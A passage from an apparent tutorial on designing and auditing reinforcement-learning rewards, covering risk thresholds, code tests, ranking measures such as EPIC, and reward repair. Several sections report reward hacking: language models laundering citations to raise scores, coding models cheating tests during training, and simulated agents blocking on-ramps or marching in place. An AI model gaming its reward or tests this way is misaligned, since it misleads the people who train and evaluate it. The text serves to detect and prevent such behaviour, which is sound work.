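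Double counting is harder to see. A reward function that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice but an injury to a pedestrian only once. Splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and damage to the car makes the overlap visible.

The fourth check normally uses a trained policy, but a scripted one also works. The designer takes a rollout with unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions with the reward function. If the original scores at least as high as the edited version, the reward function doesn't discourage the behaviour.

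These results describe research papers from 2021 or earlier, not the cars on the road today. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Scoring a crash above staying parked may also never affect training in a simulator where the car can't stay parked, but it would become dangerous if somebody reused the reward for a car that can.

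### The indifference point

The two driving rewards that passed the second check still failed the third, which concerns risk. Take a bad outcome $A$, a safe alternative $B$ and a good outcome $C$. A policy that gambles gets $C$ with probability $p$ and $A$ otherwise. The *indifference point* is the value of $p$ at which gambling and playing safe have the same expected return:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}.$$

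Above that probability, the gamble scores higher. The designer can compare $p$ with the success rate that people would demand before taking the risk.

Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection, which Knox lists, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Suppose a rollout lasts at most 100 steps, a successful crossing takes 50, and a crash happens at step 25. Waiting for the whole rollout scores −1, crossing scores 0.5 and crashing scores −10.25. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected score when 9.25 / 10.75, or 86%, of attempts succeed, so a car that crashes in 13% of its attempts scores higher on average than one that waits.

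Knox and colleagues convert the probability into a distance that people can compare with accident statistics:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a successful trip}.$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. If the crossing is 50 metres long, the invented example allows a collision about every 330 metres.

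Judged against police-reported collisions in the United States, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious reward would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for all drivers of that age by 37 to account for alcohol. But that multiplier would have to be about 2,000 times too low to close the gap.

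The same calculation works for Humanoid-v5, whose reward combines a bonus for staying up with points for forward speed. Ignoring discounting and both costs, a robot that runs at 6 m/s for all 1,000 steps earns 12,500. If it falls at step 100, it earns 1,250. Standing still earns 5,000. The indifference point is

$$p = \frac{5{,}000 - 1{,}250}{12{,}500 - 1{,}250} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Running therefore scores higher than standing if the robot has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing. This threshold depends on when the robot falls and on what else it could do.

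| Gamble | Safe alternative | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| Run at 6 m/s, may fall at step 100 | Stand still | 33% |
| Run at 6 m/s, may fall at step 300 | Stand still | 14% |
| Run at 6 m/s, may fall at step 100 | Walk at 2 m/s | 56% |
| The same run, with no extra points above 1 m/s | Stand still | 78% |

Even at its maximum, the control cost raises the first threshold only to 34%. Discounting has a much larger effect. At a discount factor of 0.99, standing still earns a discounted return of 500, while running and falling at step 100 earns about 790, so running scores higher than standing even if the fall is certain.

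If a designer wants a real robot to run only when it has a 99% chance of finishing, the penalty for falling would have to be about 739,000 points, or 59 times the return of a perfect run. An untrained robot that falls all the time might learn from such a penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection for collision penalties, and suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The final reward then sets the right level of risk, and the robot can still practice while it learns.

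The calculation shows when a reward function penalizes failure too lightly. It covers only the outcomes in the formula, and the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Testing the code

A sensible formula can still turn into a faulty program. Gymnasium's version history records two such errors in its simulated humanoid.

In Humanoid-v4, the contact cost was always 0. This doesn't matter to a designer who only wants the robot to move forward, however hard it lands. But if the designer was relying on that cost to discourage stamping, it had no effect, and changing its weight wouldn't help. Policies trained in v4 and v5 also had different rewards, which matters when comparing their results.

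Before v5, the program also gave the survival bonus on steps when the robot was "unhealthy", meaning that its torso was too high or too low. With the default settings, a rollout ends as soon as this happens, so the error adds at most one bonus of 5 points. But users can turn the stopping rule off. If the program then gave the bonus on every step, as the version history describes, a robot lying on the floor for 1,000 steps would get 5,000 points, the same as one that stood. Anyone who used an older version this way can check for the error by laying the robot down and reading its reward.

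The documentation needs checking too. Its formula for the contact cost limits the squared force to 10 and then multiplies by the weight, which would cap the cost at 0.000005 points per step. Its table of settings applies the limit to the cost itself, which would cap it at 10. The second reading is more plausible, because under the first the term would have almost no effect, but applying one large force in the simulator would show which is correct. The page also gives the simulator's time step as 0.001 seconds but uses 0.003 in the calculation next to it. A designer who copied the wrong figure, 0.001, into a new velocity term would triple the measured speed.

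A few small tests catch most errors of this kind. Gymnasium reports each reward term separately, so the designer can put the robot into a known situation and compare every term with a value worked out by hand:

- Standing still should earn the survival bonus and no forward reward.
- Moving the centre of mass 2.4 centimetres forward in one step should add 2 points.
- Dropping the robot should produce a contact cost above 0.
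- Lying on the floor should earn no survival bonus.

The learning algorithm may also change the reward after the function has computed it. Knox warns about *clipping*, which limits rewards to a fixed range. Suppose a car gets 1 point for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the car loses only 1 point for a collision, and a car that arrives 51% of the time and crashes the other 49% scores higher on average than one that stays parked.

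Code tests show whether the program computes the intended formula, but they will pass a bad formula that the program computes correctly.

### Solving a small version exactly

For a small enough task, a computer can find the best policy without trial and error. It starts at the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest reward. It then works backward one step at a time, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best future return.

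The cube task from the beginning works well for this. The reward gives 1 point for every step the cube is in the air, and the rollout ends once the cube has been in the air for 20 consecutive steps. A small version only has to track how many of the 50 steps remain and how many consecutive steps the cube has been up, which makes about 1,000 combinations. In this version, the gripper can raise or lower the cube in a single step.

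Suppose the robot has held the cube up for 19 steps. Holding it for one more step earns 1 point and ends the rollout, while lowering it earns nothing now but lets the robot continue.

| Steps remaining | Return from holding | Return from lowering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Hold |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Lower |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | Lower |

From the start, the best policy is to hold the cube for 19 steps, lower it for one, and repeat. This earns 48 points, compared with 20 for completing the task. The main advantage of this check over scoring rollouts by hand is that nobody has to think of the trick in advance.

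Booth and colleagues tested the experts' rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty task by solving the task exactly under each one. Many of the faulty rewards passed this test when the food and water were close together, so the small version of a task has to include layouts where they are far apart.

A small version of the task can only expose faults that involve what it represents. This one doesn't model grip force, so it can't show that a crushing hold earns as much reward as a gentle one. It also doesn't show whether a real learner would find the best policy.

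### Comparing the reward with a person's ranking

Hand scoring tells the designer which pairs of rollouts are in the wrong order. To compare several candidate rewards, it helps to reduce those mistakes to one score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

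$P$ counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only in the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

The five cube rollouts from the beginning give ten pairs. From best to worst in the designer's ranking, their returns were 20, 20, 10, 0 and 38. The reward gets five pairs right, ties the steady and crushing holds, and reverses all four pairs that include the double drop. That gives

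$$\sigma = \frac{5-4}{\sqrt{(9+1)\times 9}} \approx 0.11.$$

Rewarding only a completed hold gives returns of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This orders six pairs correctly, ties four and reverses none, so the coefficient is $6/\sqrt{10 \times 6} \approx 0.77$. A robot would still find this reward much harder to learn from, which the coefficient doesn't reflect because it measures only agreement with the designer.

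Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping in tasks that never end, if both rollouts in each pair have the same starting conditions.

The choice of rollouts matters because a set without a double drop would not have revealed the worst fault. Muslimani and colleagues get variety by training agents partway on different rewards and sampling rollouts from them. In the hungry-and-thirsty task, coefficients from 12 rollouts agreed closely with those from 1,200, but that environment is tiny, and a robot may need more rollouts.

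Eleven practitioners tested the measure by choosing the better of two rewards for that task. Without the coefficient, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. With it, they did so 93% of the time, or 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric instead of a person, so it was more consistent than a real expert's would be. The time measured for making the choice also excludes the time needed to produce a ranking.

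Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners the harder problem of choosing eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could see the return of each rollout under the current weights, and six also saw the coefficient, computed from one expert's choices between pairs of clips. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards touched the landing pad with at least one leg in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

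The difference is large but uncertain, with a standard error of almost 20 percentage points in each group. The work was also tedious, since participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore had a program learn the reward, using a smooth version of the coefficient as its target.

The coefficient weights every reversed pair equally. Scoring a crash above a parked car counts the same as scoring a slightly jerky stop above a smooth one, so someone should read the list of reversed pairs as well as the total.

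### Comparing one reward with another

Sometimes the designer already has a reward to compare against, such as a trusted older version or a benchmark's own reward. Training an agent on each reward and comparing the results can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, then C, then B. In training, the agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

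Their measure, the *EPIC distance*, compares the reward functions directly. It first adjusts each reward to remove the effect of potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The method then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it to a distance:

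$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 between two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 between unrelated rewards, and 1 between opposite ones.

Suppose a robot should keep a book on a shelf. Reward A gives 1 point for each step that ends with the book there. Reward B adds 5 points for putting the book on the shelf and subtracts 5 for taking it off. Reward C gives 1 point each time the robot puts it there and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ and every step equally likely, the rewards are as follows, with adjusted values in brackets:

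| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book stays on the table | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Robot puts it on the shelf | 1 (0.5) | 6 (0.5) | 1 (0.25) |
| Robot takes it off | 0 (−0.5) | −5 (−0.5) | 0 (0.25) |
| Book stays on the shelf | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−0.25) |

A and B are identical after the adjustment, so their distance is 0, even though they look very different. C looks more like A, but its distance from A is 0.71. The adjusted values show that C's reward for each placement is equivalent to half that reward for every move in either direction, so the robot does best by moving the book back and forth.

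Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is

$$16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,\frac{D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reward and $K$ grows when the chosen steps poorly represent what the best policies do. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 before $K$ and the size of the reward even enter, so a moderate distance guarantees very little.

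Because the states are random, the method can also score impossible steps, such as a cube that is on the table at one moment and at the ceiling the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may give inaccurate values on such steps because its training data included none. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of the same type as EPIC is *sound*. Roughly, this means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment.

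EPIC is most useful for checking that a rewritten or shaped reward still matches the original. For a new task with no trusted reward, a person's ranking is a better reference.

### Changing one thing in a real answer

A language model's answers are easy to edit, so auditors can use edited answers to test a reward function. HERALD, an audit method that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, starts with saved answers from a model that searches documents and cites passages. It copies each answer, changes the copy only enough to break one rule, and scores both versions. The edit succeeds if the rule-breaking copy scores at least as high as the original.

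The main test used three edits on 593 questions. The first deleted all the searches, the second cited a passage that doesn't exist, and the third, which the researchers called *citation laundering*, replaced a citation with a real passage that the model had never retrieved. For each answer, they picked the highest-scoring of up to eight laundered copies. The table shows how often each edit succeeded.

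| Reward | Delete searches | Fake citation | Laundered citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 6.66% |
| Original plus a penalty for unretrieved citations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original plus a larger set of penalties | 0% | 0% | 3.37% |

The original reward already penalised unretrieved citations, but only by about 0.08 points, so laundering could still raise the total by as much as 0.81 after the deduction. Adding 1.2 points to the penalty stopped every laundered copy from winning (0 of 593). The true rate could still be above 0, so Liu and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.50% at 95% confidence.

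The larger set of penalties did worse because laundering could remove a penalty as well as trigger one. In one saved case, the edit raised the original reward by 0.81, and the new penalty turned this gain into a loss of 0.39. But the larger set also contained a 0.8-point penalty for citing passages that didn't match the benchmark's list of evidence. The honest answer incurred that penalty and the laundered one avoided it, so with the larger set the edit raised the reward by 0.41. A designer who adds a penalty should rerun all the pairs, including those the reward already handled.

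Liu and colleagues also trained one model on the original reward and another with the added penalty. The second model's citations were somewhat better on average, with precision about 2 percentage points higher. It's hard to credit the penalty for this, because it applied to only 18 of 58,368 training attempts. In two of the seven affected groups, every attempt received the penalty, so subtracting the group average cancelled it. With just one training run per reward, the improvement could be chance. The audit gives much better evidence about the scoring than about what a model will learn from it. It also checks only whether the model retrieved a passage, not whether the passage supports the answer.

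Tests for code need a similar check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described. New tests written to repair such gaps need checking too, because 61.9% of those that language models wrote rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on a known good solution catches that mistake. The audit's checks on SWE-bench cost only \$14.36 in model fees.

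*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes using an agent to search each environment for exploitable rewards before training. The developers fix what it finds and run the search again. They also keep checking during training, because a stronger policy may find shortcuts that the search missed.

### Ranking outcomes that never happened

Collecting varied rollouts can be expensive or dangerous. For example, researchers should not give patients bad doses of insulin to test whether a reward function ranks those doses last. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes a method called EARS that uses judgements about imagined outcomes instead.

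Two copies of a language model first discuss the task, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, write code to compute them, and guess a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

The program then draws random totals from those ranges and presents them in pairs. A judge might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. Each pair differs in at most two features, and the program picks pairs whose ranking depends on which of the remaining candidate weights are used. The judge's answers determine the final weights.

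Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, with two target rewards for each. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly from the same description. The table shows some of the alignment coefficients when a language model judged using a realistic description of the goals.

| Task | Direct request | EARS |
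|---|---|---|
| Insulin, reducing health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, reducing cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Pandemic, strict and steady lockdowns | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |

EARS did worse than the direct request on the other traffic reward, which balanced speed against safe distances. Each figure averages only three runs, so the small differences mean little.

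In a separate test, the judgements came from the target reward. That reward couldn't score imagined totals directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute judge to 500 real rollouts, then evaluated the result on the same 500. This probably made EARS look better than it would on new rollouts. The results in the table don't have this problem, because there the language model judged from the written description.

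No people judged the pairs, so it is unclear whether a doctor could sensibly compare two outcomes that may be physically impossible. The study also measured agreement with the target reward but did not train policies on the rewards that EARS produced. A designer can still use the idea to check a written reward by making up pairs of totals and seeing which total in each pair the formula scores higher.

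### An order of work for one day

For someone with eight hours and a specification sheet, this order puts the cheapest checks first.

1. **Half an hour:** Rank six imagined rollouts, including doing nothing and the laziest trick, then score them.
2. **One hour:** Go through the eight sanity checks. Calculate the indifference point for the most expensive failure and compare it with a risk that people would accept.
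3. **Two hours:** Test each reward term in a situation with a known answer. Check the stopping rule, the discount factor and any clipping.
4. **Two hours:** Solve a small version exactly and watch what the best policy does. For a language model, edit saved answers so that each breaks one rule, and compare the scores.
5. **An hour and a half:** Collect a dozen varied rollouts and ask somebody other than the designer to rank them. Calculate the alignment coefficient and read every reversed pair.
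6. **One hour:** Fix what turned up and rerun the earlier checks, since a repair can create a new fault.

EPIC can wait unless there is already a trusted reward to compare against. If there is only an hour before a deadline, the best checks to do are the imagined rollouts and the indifference point. After a full day of checks, training can start overnight, with each reward term logged separately.

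## Checking the trained behaviour and repairing the reward

By morning, the total reward has almost certainly gone up, because raising it is all that training does. The robot may not have got better at the task, though. To find out, the engineer needs to know where the points came from and what the robot did to earn them.

### What to record during training

The most useful records are the separate reward terms, the task metric and a set of complete rollouts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* paused each training run at up to 20 evenly spaced points to record the policy's return on the training reward, its return on the benchmark's own reward, and its benchmark score.

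The learning algorithm should never see the task metric. Even then, if an engineer uses the metric to pick the best of 20 saved policies, the winning score will be partly luck, so the final result should come from new test rollouts. There should be enough of these to give a reliable estimate. Verma mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 8 percentage points with 36 rollouts and about 2 with 500.

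A complete rollout includes the random seed and the state, action and every reward term at each step. At 50 steps a second and 100 numbers per step, a 30-second attempt takes up about 0.6 megabytes, so there is little reason to save only the video. With the states saved, the engineer can calculate what a revised reward would have given the same behaviour, without training anything.

Suppose the robot from the specification sheet has to cross an 8-metre room. It gets 10 points per metre of progress towards the far mark, 1 point per second upright, and 1 point each time a foot rises more than 5 centimetres. It loses points for motor torque. An attempt ends when the robot arrives, falls or runs out of time. In the invented log below, each figure is an average over 256 test crossings.

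| Training update | Seconds per attempt | Progress | Upright | Foot lifts | Torque | Total | Crossings completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 60 | 22 | 26 | −12 | 96 | 55% |
| 400 | 17 | 76 | 17 | 30 | −14 | 109 | 84% |
| 600 | 24 | 70 | 24 | 55 | −20 | 129 | 52% |
| 800 | 29 | 66 | 29 | 93 | −28 | 160 | 11% |

Between updates 400 and 800, the total reward rises by 51 points while the share of completed crossings falls from 84% to 11%. The reward for foot lifts rises by 63 points, which is more than the whole increase. The saved rollouts would show the robot walking most of the way, stopping short of the mark and marching on the spot until time runs out, because reaching the mark would end the attempt and it would earn no more points. Completing the hold had the same effect in the cube task.

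The upright term also rises, but only because attempts last longer. Dividing each term by the length of the attempt shows which one reflects a change in behaviour. The upright term stays at about 1 per second, while foot lifts go from 1.8 to 3.2.

An engineer who logged only the total reward would have kept the policy from update 800. When reward rises and evaluation falls, Verma's troubleshooting guide recommends first checking the reward components and auditing the behaviour.

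Logs for language models should include answer length. Li and colleagues tracked cheating and correctness during training, and found afterwards that answer length had drifted without either measure showing it. In one of their runs, the grader could not read 23% of the answers to test problems, almost all because the model hit the length limit before finishing.

### What more capable agents do with a flawed reward

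Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of training on the wrong reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, including highway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on a true reward that was not used in training.

They sorted the proxies into three types:

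| Type | What is wrong | Example from traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right quantities, with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which raises carbon emissions |
| Ontological | A different quantity for the same idea | Average speed instead of average commute time |
| Scope | The right quantity, over too small a domain | Speed on highways but not on local streets |

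When a program controls some of the cars on a highway, raising average speed may not shorten commutes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, controlled cars trained with average speed as the reward blocked the on-ramp so that nobody could merge, and the traffic already on the highway kept moving at full speed.

Suppose forty cars are on the highway and four are on the ramp. If the four merge, all 44 slow to 24 m/s. If they stop on the ramp instead, the other forty drive at 30 m/s and the average speed across all 44 is 27.3 m/s, so blocking the ramp scores higher. The four drivers on the ramp then never arrive, while each of the other forty saves 25 seconds over a 3-kilometre trip.

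Pan and colleagues then varied how capable the agents were by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions and how accurately it could observe. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes, past a certain level of capability, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

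An engineer who tests a reward on small agents before a large run can miss an abrupt drop in the true reward, because the drop may not appear until the first large agent is trained. A gradual decline would begin to show in the small agents.

Later experiments support the finding about longer training, though extra training doesn't always do damage. When Li and colleagues left a coding model unaudited, the share of attempts in which it cheated rose from about a quarter to 53% within 40 more training steps. When *Repairing Reward Functions* continued training on corrected rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the insulin one.

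Whether agents exploit a flawed reward can also depend on the policy they start from. In a small gardening task from the same paper, agents exploited the flawed reward when they started from random weights but not when they started from a policy that already watered some of the plants. The paper also cites 2026 work by Shang and others, which identifies overrating a behaviour as the harmful kind of reward error. If a reward underrates a bad behaviour, training is even less likely to produce it.

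### What people can and cannot see in a video

Watching the robot is the obvious check, and it would catch the marching robot within seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View* tested this kind of judgement by having two raters watch 257 clips of trained policies and rate, on a five-point scale, how fully each robot had completed its task. It then used a rank correlation to compare these ratings with the benchmark's own scores for the same clips.

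| Benchmark | Typical task | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm opens a drawer or presses a button | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | A simple simulated body runs or swims | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | An arm feeds or washes a patient | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The two lowest figures seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, averaging 0.45 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching anything, so they probably missed something. On HumanoidBench, they gave lower scores than the benchmark, 0.10 against 0.33, because they didn't accept flailing forward as walking. I would trust the raters over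 the benchmark here, because a backward hop can satisfy the benchmark's reward.

Both raters scored completion on only 24 clips. Their scores correlated at 0.83, so they mostly agreed on which robots had done better. They agreed less on how natural the movement looked (a correlation of 0.54 on 17 clips). The interval for Assistax is also wide, ranging from no relationship to a strong one.

The care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons is the clearest example of the danger of relying on video. That force is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, but a simulated arm doesn't bruise, so the video would look much the same at 3 newtons. A judge needs the peak force as a number, because an average can hide a brief spike. If the tool presses with 10 newtons for 999 steps and 3,000 for one, the average is only about 13. The engineer can compare the peak with the contact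 limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people.

Speed is also hard to judge, especially from still images. The automatic judge in *A Bird's-Eye View* received twenty frames from each rollout. A HumanoidBench rollout lasts 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second, so the frames are about a second apart. A robot that rocks back and forth once a second could appear in nearly the same position in every frame. The paper recommends giving such judges the quantities that determine success, such as velocity for a speed task.

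Even with good information, a model may be a poor judge of the best policies. On low-scoring clips, the model judge in the study, Claude Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark as the human raters. On high-scoring clips, its average error rose to about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. An automated search using this judge would therefore have the most trouble telling a good policy from a very good one.

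Sending only the uncertain cases to a person may not help much. When raters reported low confidence, their ratings were no further from the benchmark than when they reported medium confidence, though the differences are small enough to be chance. In this study, people who checked the clips themselves found some of the worst problems, including camera angles that hid the outcome and incorrect task descriptions.

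### Spending a limited number of careful checks

Language models produce far too many attempts for anyone to check each one carefully, so usually every attempt gets a quick test and only a few get a stronger check, such as a full test suite. Li and colleagues ran the stronger check only on attempts that had passed the quick test. They studied which of those attempts to check and what reward to give a cheat they caught.

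GRPO, the training method, compares attempts within each group. Their rule is to sort the groups by how many attempts passed the quick test, then check every pass in each group, starting with the group that has the fewest, until the budget runs out. A cheat gets its largest boost when few others in its group pass, so each check in those groups removes the most unearned reward.

The reward for a caught cheat matters just as much. In Li and colleagues' coding experiment, a pass earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. They give a caught cheat twice the failure reward minus the pass reward, 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, instead of treating it as an ordinary failure and giving it 0.5. The table compares the two choices for a group of 16 attempts with four cheats and twelve ordinary failures, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

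| Reward for each cheat | Group average | Cheats, compared with average | Failures, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (nobody checks) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (treated as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (Li and colleagues) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Scoring cheats as failures makes every reward in the group equal, so the model learns nothing from the cheats that were caught, while cheats in unchecked groups are still reinforced. The lower reward, which ranks cheats below failures, exactly reverses the original push towards cheating.

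Li and colleagues trained the coding model for 40 more steps, with enough checks to cover a third of the passing attempts. They did three runs with each method of choosing which attempts to check.

| What they checked | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |

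All the checked runs used the reward of −2.5 for cheats. Choosing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of the passing attempts and shrank as the cheating disappeared. A related test checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step but gave cheats a reward of 0.5, and cheating stayed at 46%. With a reward of −2.5, the same choice of groups reduced cheating to 0.04%.

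Removing the cheating didn't make this model detectably better at new coding problems. In the second experiment, which used arithmetic puzzles, the model trained with targeted checks did better on test problems, answering about 5 percentage points more of them correctly than the model trained with random checks. However, this compares only one run of each.

Checking only 10% of the passing attempts left cheating above 40% in both runs, while checking 20% was enough to suppress it. The rule also assumes that groups with few passes contain a large share of the cheats. It loses its advantage once cheating has spread to groups where nearly every attempt passes, so it helps to apply it early. Li and colleagues tested small models for 40 steps and treated the strong check as reliable. If that check misses some kind of cheating, training will push the model towards it.

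Targeted checks are also a bad way to estimate how common cheating is. In the first five steps, 55–63% of the attempts that Li and colleagues chose by their rule were cheats, compared with 44–46% of those in randomly chosen groups. An engineer can estimate the overall rate by setting aside some checks for a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen passes contain no cheats, the true rate is probably below 3%.

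### Repairing the reward by hand

Once the engineer has found a fault, the easiest repair is to edit the reward by hand. This suits faults that the engineer can trace to a particular term, like the foot lifts in the log.

The engineer can easily test an edit to the reward on the saved rollouts. Suppose the foot-lift term is multiplied by a smaller weight $w$. The policy from update 400, which usually crosses the room, then gets $79 + 30w$, and the marching policy from update 800 gets $67 + 93w$. The crossing policy scores higher when $w$ is below 12/63, or about 0.19. This compares only two existing policies. Training with the new weight could produce a policy that marches faster, so the engineer still has to retrain and check the behaviour again.

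A penalty can look just as sensible but make the problem worse. Since the marching robot takes 12 seconds longer than the walking one, the engineer might subtract 4.5 points per second.

| Behaviour | Original total | With the time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Usually crosses (update 400) | 109 | 32.5 |
| Marches on the spot (update 800) | 160 | 29.5 |
| Still learning to cross (update 200) | 96 | −12 |
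| Falls over after one second | About 1 | About −3.5 |

With the penalty, crossing scores higher than marching. But a robot that is still learning now scores lower than one that throws itself on the floor, so training from scratch might never get past that stage. Recomputing the reward for every saved rollout, including the early failures, would show this in a few minutes.

### Correcting a reward from comparisons

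Sometimes people can see that the behaviour is wrong but can't say which term to change. *Repairing Reward Functions* proposes a method for this called *preference-based reward repair*. It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction $g$, which a neural network computes from the state, the action and the next state:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

Each round has four steps:

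1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect rollouts from that policy and from a *reference policy*, such as an old controller or a rough imitation of a person.
3. Ask someone to compare each rollout from one policy with each rollout from the other.
4. Fit $g$ to all the comparisons so far, add it to the written reward and start again.

Many different corrections can fit the same comparisons. If a person prefers rollout A but the written reward scores B higher, $g$ could correct the ranking by raising A's reward or lowering B's. Two penalties are therefore added when fitting $g$. The first pushes $g$ toward zero for both rollouts in pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The second pushes $g$ toward zero for the preferred rollout in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the other rollout's reward. Both penalties weaken as the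 number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the data can outweigh them.

An invented choice between four routes shows the reasoning, and its limit. The reference policy always takes route C.

| Route | Written reward | What the designer would give it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 9 |

The trained policy takes route A. A person compares A with C and prefers C, so the correction lowers A's reward below C's and changes nothing else. The next policy takes B, which the person prefers to C. The written reward already ranks B above C, so it doesn't change again. The first comparison has moved the robot from the worst route to a good one. But the robot never tries D, the best route, because the written reward underrates it and no comparison includes it.

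The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and on the gardening task, in which a robot should water every tomato on a grid. The flawed gardening reward also gives points for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered.

After two corrections, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative in three of the four tasks, and in the traffic task they tied with learning a reward from scratch. They eventually matched or beat the alternatives in all four tasks. They also produced policies that beat the reference policy, and they worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network.

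The gardening task shows why learning from scratch was harder. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points for standing on a tomato square, because rollouts that visited more of those squares had always won the comparisons. The robot therefore went to one tomato and stayed there. Correcting the written reward without a reference policy also failed, because every rollout headed for the sprinkler and the comparisons only covered the tomatoes on the way.

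A major limitation of these results is that no people took part. The program generated every preference from the true reward, with some random noise. The method also needs many comparisons. Each round used 361 for gardening and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At ten seconds per comparison, a round would take a person one hour for the smallest tasks and 17 hours for the largest, and whole pandemics may take longer than ten seconds to compare. However, 361 comparisons involve only 38 rollouts, so a person could rank those and let a program derive the pairs.

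The written reward also has to contain some information about the goal. When a random network replaced it in the gardening task, the method didn't recover good performance.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

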